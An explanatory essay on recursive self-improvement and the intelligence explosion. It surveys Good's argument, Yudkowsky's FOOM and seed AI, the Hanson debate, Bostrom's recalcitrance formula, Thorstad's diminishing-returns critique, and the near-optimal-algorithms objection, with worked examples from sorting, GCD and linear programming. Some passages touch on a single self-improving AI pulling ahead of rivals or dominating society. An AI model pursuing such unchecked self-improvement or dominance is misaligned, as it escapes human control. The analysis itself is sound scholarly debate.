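# Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion: would an AI that improves itself quickly become superhuman?

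## What the argument says and what it assumes

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system helps make itself, or its successor, more capable. Some researchers expect this loop to lead to an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing acceleration that takes AI far beyond human ability in a short time. The loop already exists in a modest form, since engineers at AI companies use AI systems to write much of the code for the next ones. People were asking whether it could lead to an explosion before any of these systems existed, and the answer depends on assumptions that the best-known statements of the argument mostly leave out.

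### Good's argument

The idea entered the literature through the statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that many quotations omit. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth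 century.

Good leaves implicit in that paragraph that the design step has to repeat. As the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the first machine must make a second, the second a third, and so on. Repetition alone does not produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale of ability, the second 1.5, the third 1.75, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is better than its maker, as Good requires, yet none ever reaches 2. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore depends on the size of successive gains, and he gave no argument that they would be large enough.

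Good also expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess at the principles behind later machines, since machines would devise them.

### Seed AI and FOOM

From around 2000, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the loop a more definite mechanism. He imagined a seed AI, a program designed from the start to understand and rewrite its own code. His fullest early account of why this would matter appeared in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

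Yudkowsky starts from the premise that people have improved their tools, their knowledge and their methods of inquiry, but have never redesigned the brain that does the improving. An AI could redesign itself. Suppose a programmer asks it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. For an ordinary program this is a task like any other, but an AI that stores its own memories with the old algorithm can install the new one in itself and then do its next task better.

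Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, illustrates the difference with a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. After fifty years, an owner who spends the interest has received $25,000 and still holds $10,000, while one who reinvests it at the same rate holds about $115,000. The rate of return is the same in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from feeding the output back in.

FOOM is the informal name for a very fast explosion of this kind, one that takes days to months and usually happens inside a single AI project. In Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's position, an AI would go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week. Yudkowsky accepted that some self-modifying programs would not do this, and he gave two examples. The first is an optimising compiler, which translates source code into fast machine code. If a programmer runs it on its own source code, the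 result is a faster compiler, perhaps by 50 per cent. But the faster copy produces exactly the same translations, so a second pass changes nothing. The second is EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980 and that could revise its own rules of thumb. It made a few useful revisions and then stopped making progress.

Yudkowsky inferred from such cases, and from the history of evolution and technology, that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode. He thought progress at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. This is a strong claim about curves that nobody had measured, and he conceded in the same essay that his equations could not really describe a self-improving AI.

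The systems now in use are closer to Good's guess than to a seed AI. Their abilities lie in billions of numbers set by training, rather than in a readable program that a model could open and edit. AI systems therefore contribute to self-improvement mostly by helping to build their successors. They write training code, help run experiments and produce data, and a company then trains a new model. Each round takes time and computing power, most of which a seed AI would avoid by editing its own source code.

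### Optimisation power

To say that one system is "much smarter" than another, we need a scale. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one that depends only on results. Optimisation power is how reliably a system brings about outcomes that rank high on its goal among all possible outcomes. To compute it, one counts the possible outcomes that the system likes at least as much as the one it reached, and divides by the total number of possible outcomes. Optimisation power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of that fraction.

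If a task has 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a system reaches the single best one, it has hit a target containing 1/1,024 of the outcomes. Since 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power, the system has exerted 10 bits. Each further bit halves the size of the target, so 20 bits is enough to hit a target of about one in a million.

The measure leaves out effort, as several readers objected at the time. A person with no skill can draw outcomes at random and keep the best. About 1,024 draws will typically yield around 10 bits, an eleventh bit takes about 1,024 more, and a twelfth takes another 2,048. Each extra bit therefore doubles the total number of draws a blind search needs, and much of the dispute over the intelligence explosion is about whether skilled AI design can avoid this doubling. Yudkowsky therefore reserved the word "intelligence" for optimisation that is efficient and works across many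 domains. He also granted that nobody can calculate the number of bits for the vast majority of real problems, so the scale helps clarify the argument but does little to test it.

### Algorithms and running time

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an answer. For example, a program can always sort a list of numbers, though slowly, by searching the whole list for the smallest number, putting it first, searching the rest for the next smallest, and so on.

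Computer scientists judge an algorithm mainly by how its running time grows with the size of the problem. The method just described compares nearly every number with every other, which takes 45 comparisons for a list of 10, 4,950 for a list of 100, and about 500 billion for a list of a million. Merge sort, a standard textbook method, splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the sorted halves. It needs about 20 million comparisons for a million numbers, some 25,000 times fewer, and its advantage grows with the length of the list.

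A constant-factor gain, by contrast, gives the same speedup whatever the size of the problem. If a programmer rewrites the slow method so that each comparison takes half as long, the program runs twice as fast whether the list has ten items or a million. The compiler that speeds itself up by 50 per cent gains a constant factor, and that gain doesn't make the next one easier to find.

### Five premises

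Good's argument and its successors rest on five premises, and different conclusions need different numbers of them.

The argument first assumes that the AI can design AI. Good's definition guarantees this, since his machine surpasses people at everything. But self-improvement only requires a system to do AI research well, and it could do that while being poor at poetry or plumbing. A system could also write excellent code but lack the judgement to choose which experiment to run. If this assumption fails, AI remains a tool that speeds up parts of the work.

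The argument also assumes that greater ability yields further improvements, so a system that is better at AI research must speed up that research by a useful amount. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a note in July 2026 to accompany an economic model of the loop. They call the effect of greater AI ability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the economic model. The effect can easily be small. If AI halves the time that a team spends writing code, and writing code is a fifth of the work, the project takes nine-tenths as long as before. Together, these two premises support only the conclusion that AI research will speed up to some extent.

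A self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth in AI ability that keeps speeding up without more outside staff or chips, also requires that the returns do not shrink too fast. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as the central question and compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, each neutron leads on average to *k* further neutrons, and the reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Similarly, if each improvement to an AI makes possible another that is 0.9 times as large, the total gain levels off at ten times the first gain. If each is 1.1 times as large as the last, the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth improvement is more than a hundred times the size of the first. The two cases would look much alike over the first few rounds, which is one reason an early speed-up is weak evidence of an explosion.

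The sceptical case, as Yudkowsky states it, is that for most interesting tasks a steady gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power. An AI that puts work *w* into improving itself then gets back only the logarithm of *w*. If *w* is 1,024 and the logarithm is base 2, the first return is 10. Adding that 10 to *w* raises the return to 10.01402, and a further round raises it only to 10.01404, so the series has nearly converged after one step. Economists model the same question with a growth equation, in which the outcome depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

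An intelligence explosion in Good's sense also requires that machine ability can rise far above the human level, because he claimed that machines would far surpass humans. Even strong returns achieve little if the limit is just above that level. The gains could come from better algorithms, faster chips, more chips, or many copies of one system working together. Yudkowsky describes a sceptical scenario in which none of these helps much. Engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of such machines accomplish only slightly more than one.

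Finally, FOOM requires that no slow process outside the machine limit how fast the AI improves. The physicist Enrico Fermi's first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. According to Yudkowsky, a reactor with the same *k* that did not rely on delayed neutrons would have doubled its neutron level every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. In AI, the counterpart of a delayed neutron is any step that a better program cannot speed up, such as building a chip factory or waiting for an experiment to finish.

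Ord makes a related point about generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes. If every generation takes three months, only four fit into a year, however large each improvement is. If the first takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an endless series fits into six months. No real process would follow that series to its end, but it shows how much the fastest scenarios depend on generation time falling towards zero. METR's note lists data, experiments and the computing power for training and running models among the things that might make an acceleration fizzle out. Its researchers do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

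FOOM in its usual form also requires a single project to pull away from everyone else. Hanson's main disagreement with Yudkowsky was over this point. An explosion that spread across an industry, or one that took ten years, would satisfy the other premises without being a FOOM.

### The near-optimal objection

Mathematicians have proved that every algorithm that sorts by comparison needs at least a certain number of steps on some inputs, and merge sort already comes close to that minimum. One old objection is that the standard algorithms for many other precisely defined problems, found over decades of search, are also near the best possible. An AI rewriting its own program would then find that people had already made the large savings. It might still improve constant factors and run two or five times as fast, but, like the compiler, it would get that gain only once. If this is right, there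 is little room above human level, at least in software, and so returns would not hold up from one round to the next. AI could still do AI design, and a better designer could still get better results for a while. The objection has no bearing on how long an experiment takes. It therefore leaves room for some speed-up, but not for an explosion driven by software alone. It also depends on the assumption that the limits on sorting and similar tasks are limits on intelligence too.

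The table lists what each side has to assume about each premise. Believers in FOOM need every assumption in their column to be true, so a sceptic needs only one from the other column to be true.

| Premise | Believers assume | Sceptics assume |
|---|---|---|
| AI design is a task the AI can do | AI research is intellectual work like any other | AI does well-specified parts, and people must still choose the problems |
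| Greater ability yields further improvements | An abler system finds improvements that its makers missed | Progress needs countless small insights from a large community |
| Returns do not shrink too fast | Each gain opens the way to another at least as large | Equal gains cost exponentially more effort |
| There is much room above human level | The human brain is nowhere near a ceiling | Standard algorithms are near optimal, or extra intelligence achieves little |
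| Nothing slow outside the machine sets the pace | Software changes and existing chips are enough for a long run of gains | Experiments, data and chip production hold the loop back |

### Competing definitions of recursive self-improvement

People who argue over whether recursive self-improvement has begun often mean different things by it. Yudkowsky wanted the term to refer only to an AI rewriting its own thinking, and he objected to writers who stretched it to cover humanity's invention of farming or science. Usage has since varied, and METR found agreement only on the core idea that model abilities feed back into model improvements. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark, of the AI company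 Anthropic, reserve it for growth that is fully autonomous. Recursive self-improvement is already routine by Karpathy and Musk's definition, but no amount of ordinary AI-assisted coding would meet the other two. METR's researchers gave up the term for technical purposes and ask instead whether feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

Some participants in the policy debate also distinguish weak from strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology is a key input in making better versions of itself, as iron tools were for ironworkers and software is for programmers. It is strong when a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Weak recursion is common in the history of technology, but there is no known case of strong recursion.

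This distinction concerns who runs the loop, whereas METR's concerns how much improvement the loop produces. Progress could accelerate year after year at a company whose staff set every goal, so evidence that people remain in charge does not show that the feedback is weak. Evidence of full autonomy would not show that an explosion had started, because a system that designed its successor with no human help might gain 5 per cent and stall.

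From here on, recursive self-improvement means any loop in which an AI system's abilities help to make that system or its successor more able. This broad sense is close to that of Ord, who applies the term whether people or machines do most of the work and whether the gains explode or fizzle. "Weak" and "strong" describe how far the AI runs the loop by itself. "Self-sustaining acceleration" is METR's term for the claim that growth keeps speeding up without an increase in outside inputs.

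## Reasoning from evolution, economic growth and past inventions

Nobody has yet run the whole self-improvement loop and measured the result, so both sides have argued from precedent. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at length on the blog they then shared about which past events a self-improving AI would most resemble. Yudkowsky argued mainly from the evolution of the human brain and nuclear chain reactions, and Hanson from the history of tools and long-run economic growth.

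### Tools that improve tools

In the opening posts of his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson describes an imaginary company called UberTool. It picks a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and repeats the cycle until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, and sometimes a group of them improves unusually fast. But these bursts usually run out, and by his count no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

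The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the computer engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 his team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

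Engelbart's project is a single case, and its funding ran out, so we can't infer from it where a well-funded self-improvement loop would have stopped. Yudkowsky thought the loop itself was too weak. He thought the key factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement, and that this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should build up an advantage any faster than human teams with tools.

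One commenter objected that chip engineers already design chips on computers, so Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, was already recursive. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed a test. He asked how much the next generation of chips would slow down if Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998, and how much progress would speed up if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could copy the design. The more strongly recursive chip design is, the larger both effects should be. Yudkowsky, who did not work at Intel, said he could not answer either question.

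### Growth rates and the question of a single winner

Hanson took the possibility of fast change seriously. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the hunter-gatherer population doubled about every quarter of a million years. After farming began some 10,000 years ago, the number of farmers doubled about every 900 years, roughly 250 times as fast. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of steady exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Output grew about a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before. He took this as weak evidence that a new period could begin within a century, with an economy that doubles in days. His later post *Testing My Growth Model* gives a doubling time of a month or less for the new period, after a transition of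 under five years.

The extrapolation rests on only two transitions, and the estimates for the earlier one are poor. Even so, it predicts a change as disruptive as many versions of the intelligence explosion. Unlike Yudkowsky, Hanson expected the gains to spread across the whole economy. The form of life that all known organisms share seems to have wiped out any others on Earth, but farming and industry left much smaller gaps between winners and losers. Hanson attributed the smaller gaps mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors, partly because they shared standards. If rivals can see and copy what a leading AI project is doing, it doesn't stay far ahead for long.

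### Brains and chain reactions

Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard and preferred the step from ape to human. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* points out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in mental ability had been exponentially harder to achieve than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". In *New report*, which announced the paper, he cautioned that the growth of hominid brains suggests extra brain tissue brought increasing benefits for survival and reproduction, presumably because the wiring was improving, but doesn't directly show how much intelligence a bigger brain adds.

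The argument is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that returns must already have collapsed at the human level. But evolution lacked the feedback loop proposed for AI, because natural selection did not get better at design as the animals it produced got smarter. The evolutionary record is therefore some evidence of how hard a particular stretch of improvement was for a process without foresight, but very little evidence of what would happen if an AI took over the work of improving itself.

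Yudkowsky used the nuclear chain reaction as an example of a process that changes character at a threshold. In his account, given in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* and the 2013 paper, Fermi's team stacked layers of uranium and graphite in a court at the University of Chicago. Fermi calculated that *k*, the neutron multiplication factor, would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. Rods covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium held the reaction down while the team added layer 57. On 2 December 1942 they drew out a rod six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then flattened. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the total increase as 16,000-fold.

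The level flattened on the earlier pulls because the chain started by each stray neutron eventually died out. Such a chain contains 100 neutrons on average when *k* is 0.99 and 1,000 when *k* is 0.999, so raising *k* raises the plateau, but the level still flattens as long as *k* is below 1. At 1.0006, the value Fermi reached, the chain never ends and the level keeps rising. That value is less than a fifth of one per cent above 0.999, and somebody who judged only by the earlier pulls would have expected the level to flatten again.

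In 2008 Yudkowsky presented this as an important lesson of history, but in 2013 he wrote in a footnote that he intended no argument by analogy. The comparison fails in at least two ways. Extra neutrons don't change *k*, whereas an AI that becomes better at research might find the next improvement easier or harder to reach. Also, an AI, or the company running it, will try to get around whatever is holding it back, which uranium doesn't do with a control rod. Yudkowsky took this second difference as a reason to study the problem with the tools of economics.

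### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The 2013 paper calls the disputed quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning the thinking ability a system gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself, through more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. Suppose an AI spends 1,000 hours improving its own software and then does everything 20 per cent faster. The next 1,000 hours' worth of work takes only 833 hours. The dispute is over whether that work makes the AI another 20 per cent faster, or 2 per cent, or 40.

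Yudkowsky sketches three answers. In a fizzle, returns shrink so fast that the process stops almost immediately. In what he calls "intelligence combustion", *k* is only slightly above 1, as he thinks it has been for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI then speeds up growth gradually, and no single system contributes more than a small fraction of the progress. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. In an explosion, an AI can reinvest quickly by rewriting its software or acquiring more servers, without waiting for new chip factories.

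He asked each side to write down its own returns curve and state which historical observations would refute it, so that the choice of precedent would no longer decide the argument. He did not claim to have measured the returns himself.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question a compact form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

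Optimisation power here means the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Yudkowsky uses the term for a different quantity, measured in bits. Recalcitrance is how much quality-weighted design effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit from its current level.

Bostrom's definition of recalcitrance makes the formula true of any history of progress, fast or slow. To predict anything, we must also assume how recalcitrance changes as the system gets smarter. Call the system's intelligence *I*, and suppose the AI does all the design work itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to *I*. The table gives four possibilities.

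| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | Proportional to *I*² | Hyperbolic: reaches infinity at a finite date, on paper |
| Stays constant | Proportional to *I* | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | Constant | Linear |
| Rises as *I*² | Proportional to 1/*I* | Slower and slower |

Bostrom's illustration uses the first row. He supposes that AI systems double in capacity every 18 months while human design effort stays roughly constant, which is about the rate that Moore's law and better software had together produced. Because constant effort produces exponential growth, recalcitrance must fall as 1/*I*. If the AI also adds effort of its own, equal to the human effort at the start and growing with *I*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

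Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes both that design effort stayed constant and that intelligence doubled along with hardware. Economists estimate that it took eighteen times as much research to double the density of chips in 2014 as in 1971. The number of transistors on leading chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of increasing intelligence, has been rising strongly.

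Thorstad's figures on effort are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than he suggests. The eighteen-fold rise is in effort per doubling, whereas Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per unit of improvement. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so a doubling from the 2014 level added around two million times as many transistors as a doubling from the 1971 level. Since it took only eighteen times the effort, the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. If transistor counts were a measure of intelligence, growth would still be hyperbolic.

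So Thorstad's conclusion depends on his other point, that intelligence rises far more slowly than hardware. He cites evidence that game-playing, weather prediction and protein folding have improved at best linearly while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. If these improvements are measured in the right units, recalcitrance has risen steeply, but Bostrom's formula doesn't determine which units are right.

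### Diminishing returns

Thorstad argues more broadly against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, which says that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than that of people. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty US-approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that research slows because the remaining problems are harder, which would still be true if AI did the research.

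The computer scientist Toby Walsh had made a related point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). AI systems might keep improving exponentially and still gain little in intelligence, because the problems they have to solve could grow harder even faster. He called this the "complexity brake", a term he borrowed from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen.

Arguments for an explosion often rely on the philosopher David Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers reasons by induction, as Yampolskiy explains in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh. If each AI can make a slightly better one, enough generations lead to superintelligence, provided the thesis holds at every step. Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped produce the computer,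 with an average person, who would have produced nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the start of a field, when discoveries come most easily. The comparison also conflates general intelligence with a talent for designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than he was but less gifted at design.

A trend can look explosive for decades and then level off. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted world population with a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in 2026. Thorstad cites United Nations projections that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

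Thorstad also expects slow steps to limit how fast AI can improve itself. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Mining, building factories and generating power are hard to speed up, and the transistors on the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. He doesn't think these objections rule out an explosion, but he thinks they make the claim extraordinary, so its defenders need correspondingly strong evidence.

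The main reply is that diminishing returns do not rule out acceleration. The same number of researchers will find less each year, but a working self-improvement loop also supplies more researchers. Thorstad himself notes that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. His chip example suggests that these can be mild. Research effort doubled about four times while capacity doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of capacity. Measurements are needed to tell whether AI software behaves the same way.

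It is also unclear how much research extra copies of an AI would do. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson wrote *Rebooting the singularity* in reply to recent philosophical criticism. In an online discussion, a reader of the draft objected that a newly hired engineer brings a company new ideas and training, while a second copy of an AI brings neither. Kirk-Giannini or Davidson responded with the example of a talented engineer called Ava. Duplicating her might be better than hiring, because each new hire is less talented than the last. The reader accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of her blind spots. That seems right to me about identical copies, but how much it matters depends on how far training could make the copies differ.

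## The objection that standard algorithms are already near optimal

Thorstad's case against an explosion relies on how research slowed in other fields, so anyone who thinks AI research is different can reject it. The near-optimal objection doesn't depend on precedent, because no designer, however intelligent, can beat a proven limit on an algorithm.

### The argument on LessWrong

An early version of this objection appeared in 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion forum founded by Yudkowsky. In *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?*, a user called Mass_Driver asked how self-improvement might fail. Humanity might destroy itself first, hardware might reach a physical limit, or there might be a "software fail", in which an AI understands its own source code and can rewrite it, but no more efficient version exists. Mass_Driver did not say this was likely, and thought an AI that soon hit a hard limit might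 still be able to dominate society.

Another user, JoshuaZ, who had helped with the post, gave examples in the comments. JoshuaZ argued that the standard methods for linear programming and for finding greatest common divisors were already close to the theoretical optimum. Other problems that an AI would face in designing circuits or managing its memory belong to a family for which nobody has found a fast algorithm, and most computer scientists think none exists. Users returned to the argument in several threads over the next year or so. Some limited it to an AI that improves only its software, because better computers would give an AI much more room to improve.

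Put together from those discussions, the argument goes like this:

1. An AI on fixed hardware can improve only by running better algorithms.
2. The algorithms that matter are procedures for precisely defined problems, such as sorting a list or finding a greatest common divisor.
3. For many of these problems, the standard algorithm is close to a lower bound, a proven minimum number of steps for any algorithm.
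4. Many of the remaining problems are so hard that no fast algorithm for them exists.
5. An AI can still improve constant factors, but those gains are limited and don't lead to further ones.
6. So self-improvement through software soon stops.

No theorem can settle whether intelligence consists of such procedures, but the claims about lower bounds and hard problems are mathematical, and sorting is the example that best supports them.

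### Why sorting by comparison has a floor

Three different numbers can arrive in six orders. Each comparison of two numbers has two possible results, so two comparisons have at most four combinations of results, and at least two of the six orders must produce the same combination. An algorithm that always stops after two comparisons would rearrange both of those orders in the same way and sort one of them incorrectly. Any correct method that sorts by comparing numbers therefore needs a third comparison on some inputs.

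The same counting works for a list of any length. A list of *n* different items can arrive in *n*! orders, where *n*! is 1 × 2 × 3 × … × *n*. An algorithm that makes *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^*k* of them. It can sort every list correctly only if 2^*k* is at least *n*!, so *k* must be at least log₂(*n*!).

For a million items, log₂(*n*!) is about 18.49 million. Merge sort never needs more than 18,951,425 comparisons for a list of that length, so a perfect method could save at most about 2.5 per cent of them. The proof covers every algorithm that sorts by comparing items, including undiscovered ones, so even a superintelligent programmer could not beat this limit. If the rest of an AI's software had bounds like this one, the objection would be very strong.

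The bound applies only to the worst case, and real lists often contain stretches that are already in order. Timsort, which Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002, detects these stretches, so it needs only 999,999 comparisons to confirm that a million items are already sorted.

A programmer can also avoid the bound by using a method that never compares two numbers with each other. Radix sort deals numbers into piles according to their digits. To sort 32, 21, 12 and 31, it first deals them by the last digit, which puts 21 and 31 in one pile and 32 and 12 in another. It picks the piles up in order, giving 21, 31, 32, 12, and then deals again by the first digit. The piles now hold 12, then 21, then 31 and 32, so the list is sorted.

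To sort a million six-digit numbers, radix sort can read three digits at a time and use 1,000 piles. It then needs two passes, or two million placements, whereas any comparison sort needs at least about 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. A placement and a comparison don't take the same time, and radix sort is usually only a few times faster in practice. It also needs keys that can be split into digits, and longer keys take more passes. Radix sort can go below the lower bound because that bound applies only to algorithms that sort by comparing items.

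### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. Around 300 BC, Euclid described a method for finding it, which is to divide the larger number by the smaller, then repeat with the smaller number and the remainder until a division is exact. For 1,071 and 462, the first remainder is 147. Dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and 21 divides 147 exactly, so the answer is 21.

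JoshuaZ claimed that the best modern versions of Euclid's algorithm for finding greatest common divisors are not much more efficient than the original. This is about right for numbers that fit in a single machine word. Euclid's algorithm takes roughly forty divisions for a typical pair of 64-bit numbers, and the alternatives are faster only by a constant factor.

The claim is wrong for very long numbers. Each division shortens the numbers by only about half a decimal digit on average, so two numbers of a million digits need about two million divisions. Most of these divisions involve numbers hundreds of thousands of digits long. The total work grows as the square of the number of digits.

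The half-gcd method, which Donald Knuth and Arnold Schönhage developed in 1970 and 1971, uses the fact that the early divisions depend almost entirely on the leading digits. It computes the results of a long run of divisions from those digits alone and combines them into a table of four numbers. It then applies them all to the full numbers at once with a few large multiplications. The method is recursive, so it processes the leading digits in the same way, starting with their own leading digits. With fast multiplication, the work grows roughly as *n* × (log *n*)². When *n* is a million, *n*² is a trillion and *n* × (log₂ *n*)² is about 400 million, which is about 2,500 times less. Constant factors reduce the practical advantage, and GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on long numbers, switches to half-gcd only when the numbers have thousands of digits.

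JoshuaZ also made a weaker claim, that the best known method is provably close to the best possible, and this is better supported. Any method has to read all *n* digits, so it needs at least about *n* steps, and the half-gcd method exceeds that minimum only by a factor of about (log *n*)². But that factor is still about 400 for numbers of a million digits, and nobody has proved that it is necessary. Nobody knows, either, whether thousands of processors working in parallel could finish the calculation much sooner. It took over 2,200 years for anyone to improve on the growth rate of Euclid's method, so the method's age was never good evidence that it was optimal.

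The multiplication step has a similar history. Around 1960 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could multiply two *n*-digit numbers in fewer than about *n*² steps, which is what the method taught in schools takes. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student who heard him present the conjecture at a seminar, found a method within about a week whose number of steps grows as *n*^1.585. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reduced the growth to *n* log *n*. Many experts believe this is the limit, but it is unproven, as Kolmogorov's conjecture was.

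### Linear programming

Linear programming means maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. A bakery solves a linear program when it works out how many loaves and cakes to make for the most profit from a fixed amount of flour and oven time. The possible combinations form a shape with straight edges, and at least one best solution lies at a corner. This remains true with more products, each of which adds a dimension to the shape.

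George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 moves from corner to corner, improving the result each time. It usually finishes quickly, but nobody could guarantee that it would. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published a family of distorted cubes on which Dantzig's version of the method visits every corner. A cube with *n* variables has 2^*n* corners, so 50 variables give more than a quadrillion. Nobody then knew of any method that was guaranteed to be fast.

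In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found a method for linear programming whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem, though it turned out to be slow in practice. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar published a method with a better guarantee that could also compete with simplex on real problems. It moves through the interior of the set of possible solutions, while simplex moves along the edges. The idea was partly a rediscovery, since the Soviet mathematician Ilya Dikin had published a closely related method in 1967 that attracted little notice. David Shanno's chapter in *Optimization Stories* (2012), a special volume of the journal *Documenta Mathematica*, discusses who invented the interior-point method. A better approach to one of the most commercially important problems in computing therefore went almost unused for years after it was published.

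For a problem with *n* variables and about as many constraints, Karmarkar's bound on the running time grows as *n*^3.5, multiplied by a factor that depends on the precision of the numbers. Pravin Vaidya reduced the exponent to 2.5 in 1989, and Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song reduced it to about 2.37 in 2019, nine years after JoshuaZ had called linear programming close to optimal. The only obvious lower bound is *n*², the time it takes to read the constraints. Mathematicians don't know whether the dependence on precision is necessary, a question that Stephen Smale put on his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

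Another commenter on LessWrong asked how linear programming could be near its optimum when solvers had become so much faster in recent decades. JoshuaZ conceded that the claim had been imprecise, and said that it was about growth rates, whereas the solvers had improved the constant factors enormously.

This reply weakens the fifth step of the argument, because an algorithm can have the best possible growth rate and still leave vast room for improvement. An extreme example is the universal search method that Leonid Levin described in 1973 for any problem whose solutions are easy to check. It runs every possible program side by side, gives shorter programs more time, and stops when one of them produces a correct solution. Apart from a constant factor, it is as fast as the fastest program that exists for the problem, even if nobody has found that program. But the constant doubles with each additional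 bit of that program's length. If the best program is 1,000 bits long, the constant is around 2^1000, a number of about 300 digits, which makes the search too slow for any substantial use even though it is optimal by the usual theoretical standard.

### Matrix multiplication

Training and running today's AI systems consist largely of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns computes *n*² entries with *n* multiplications each, or *n*³ multiplications in total.

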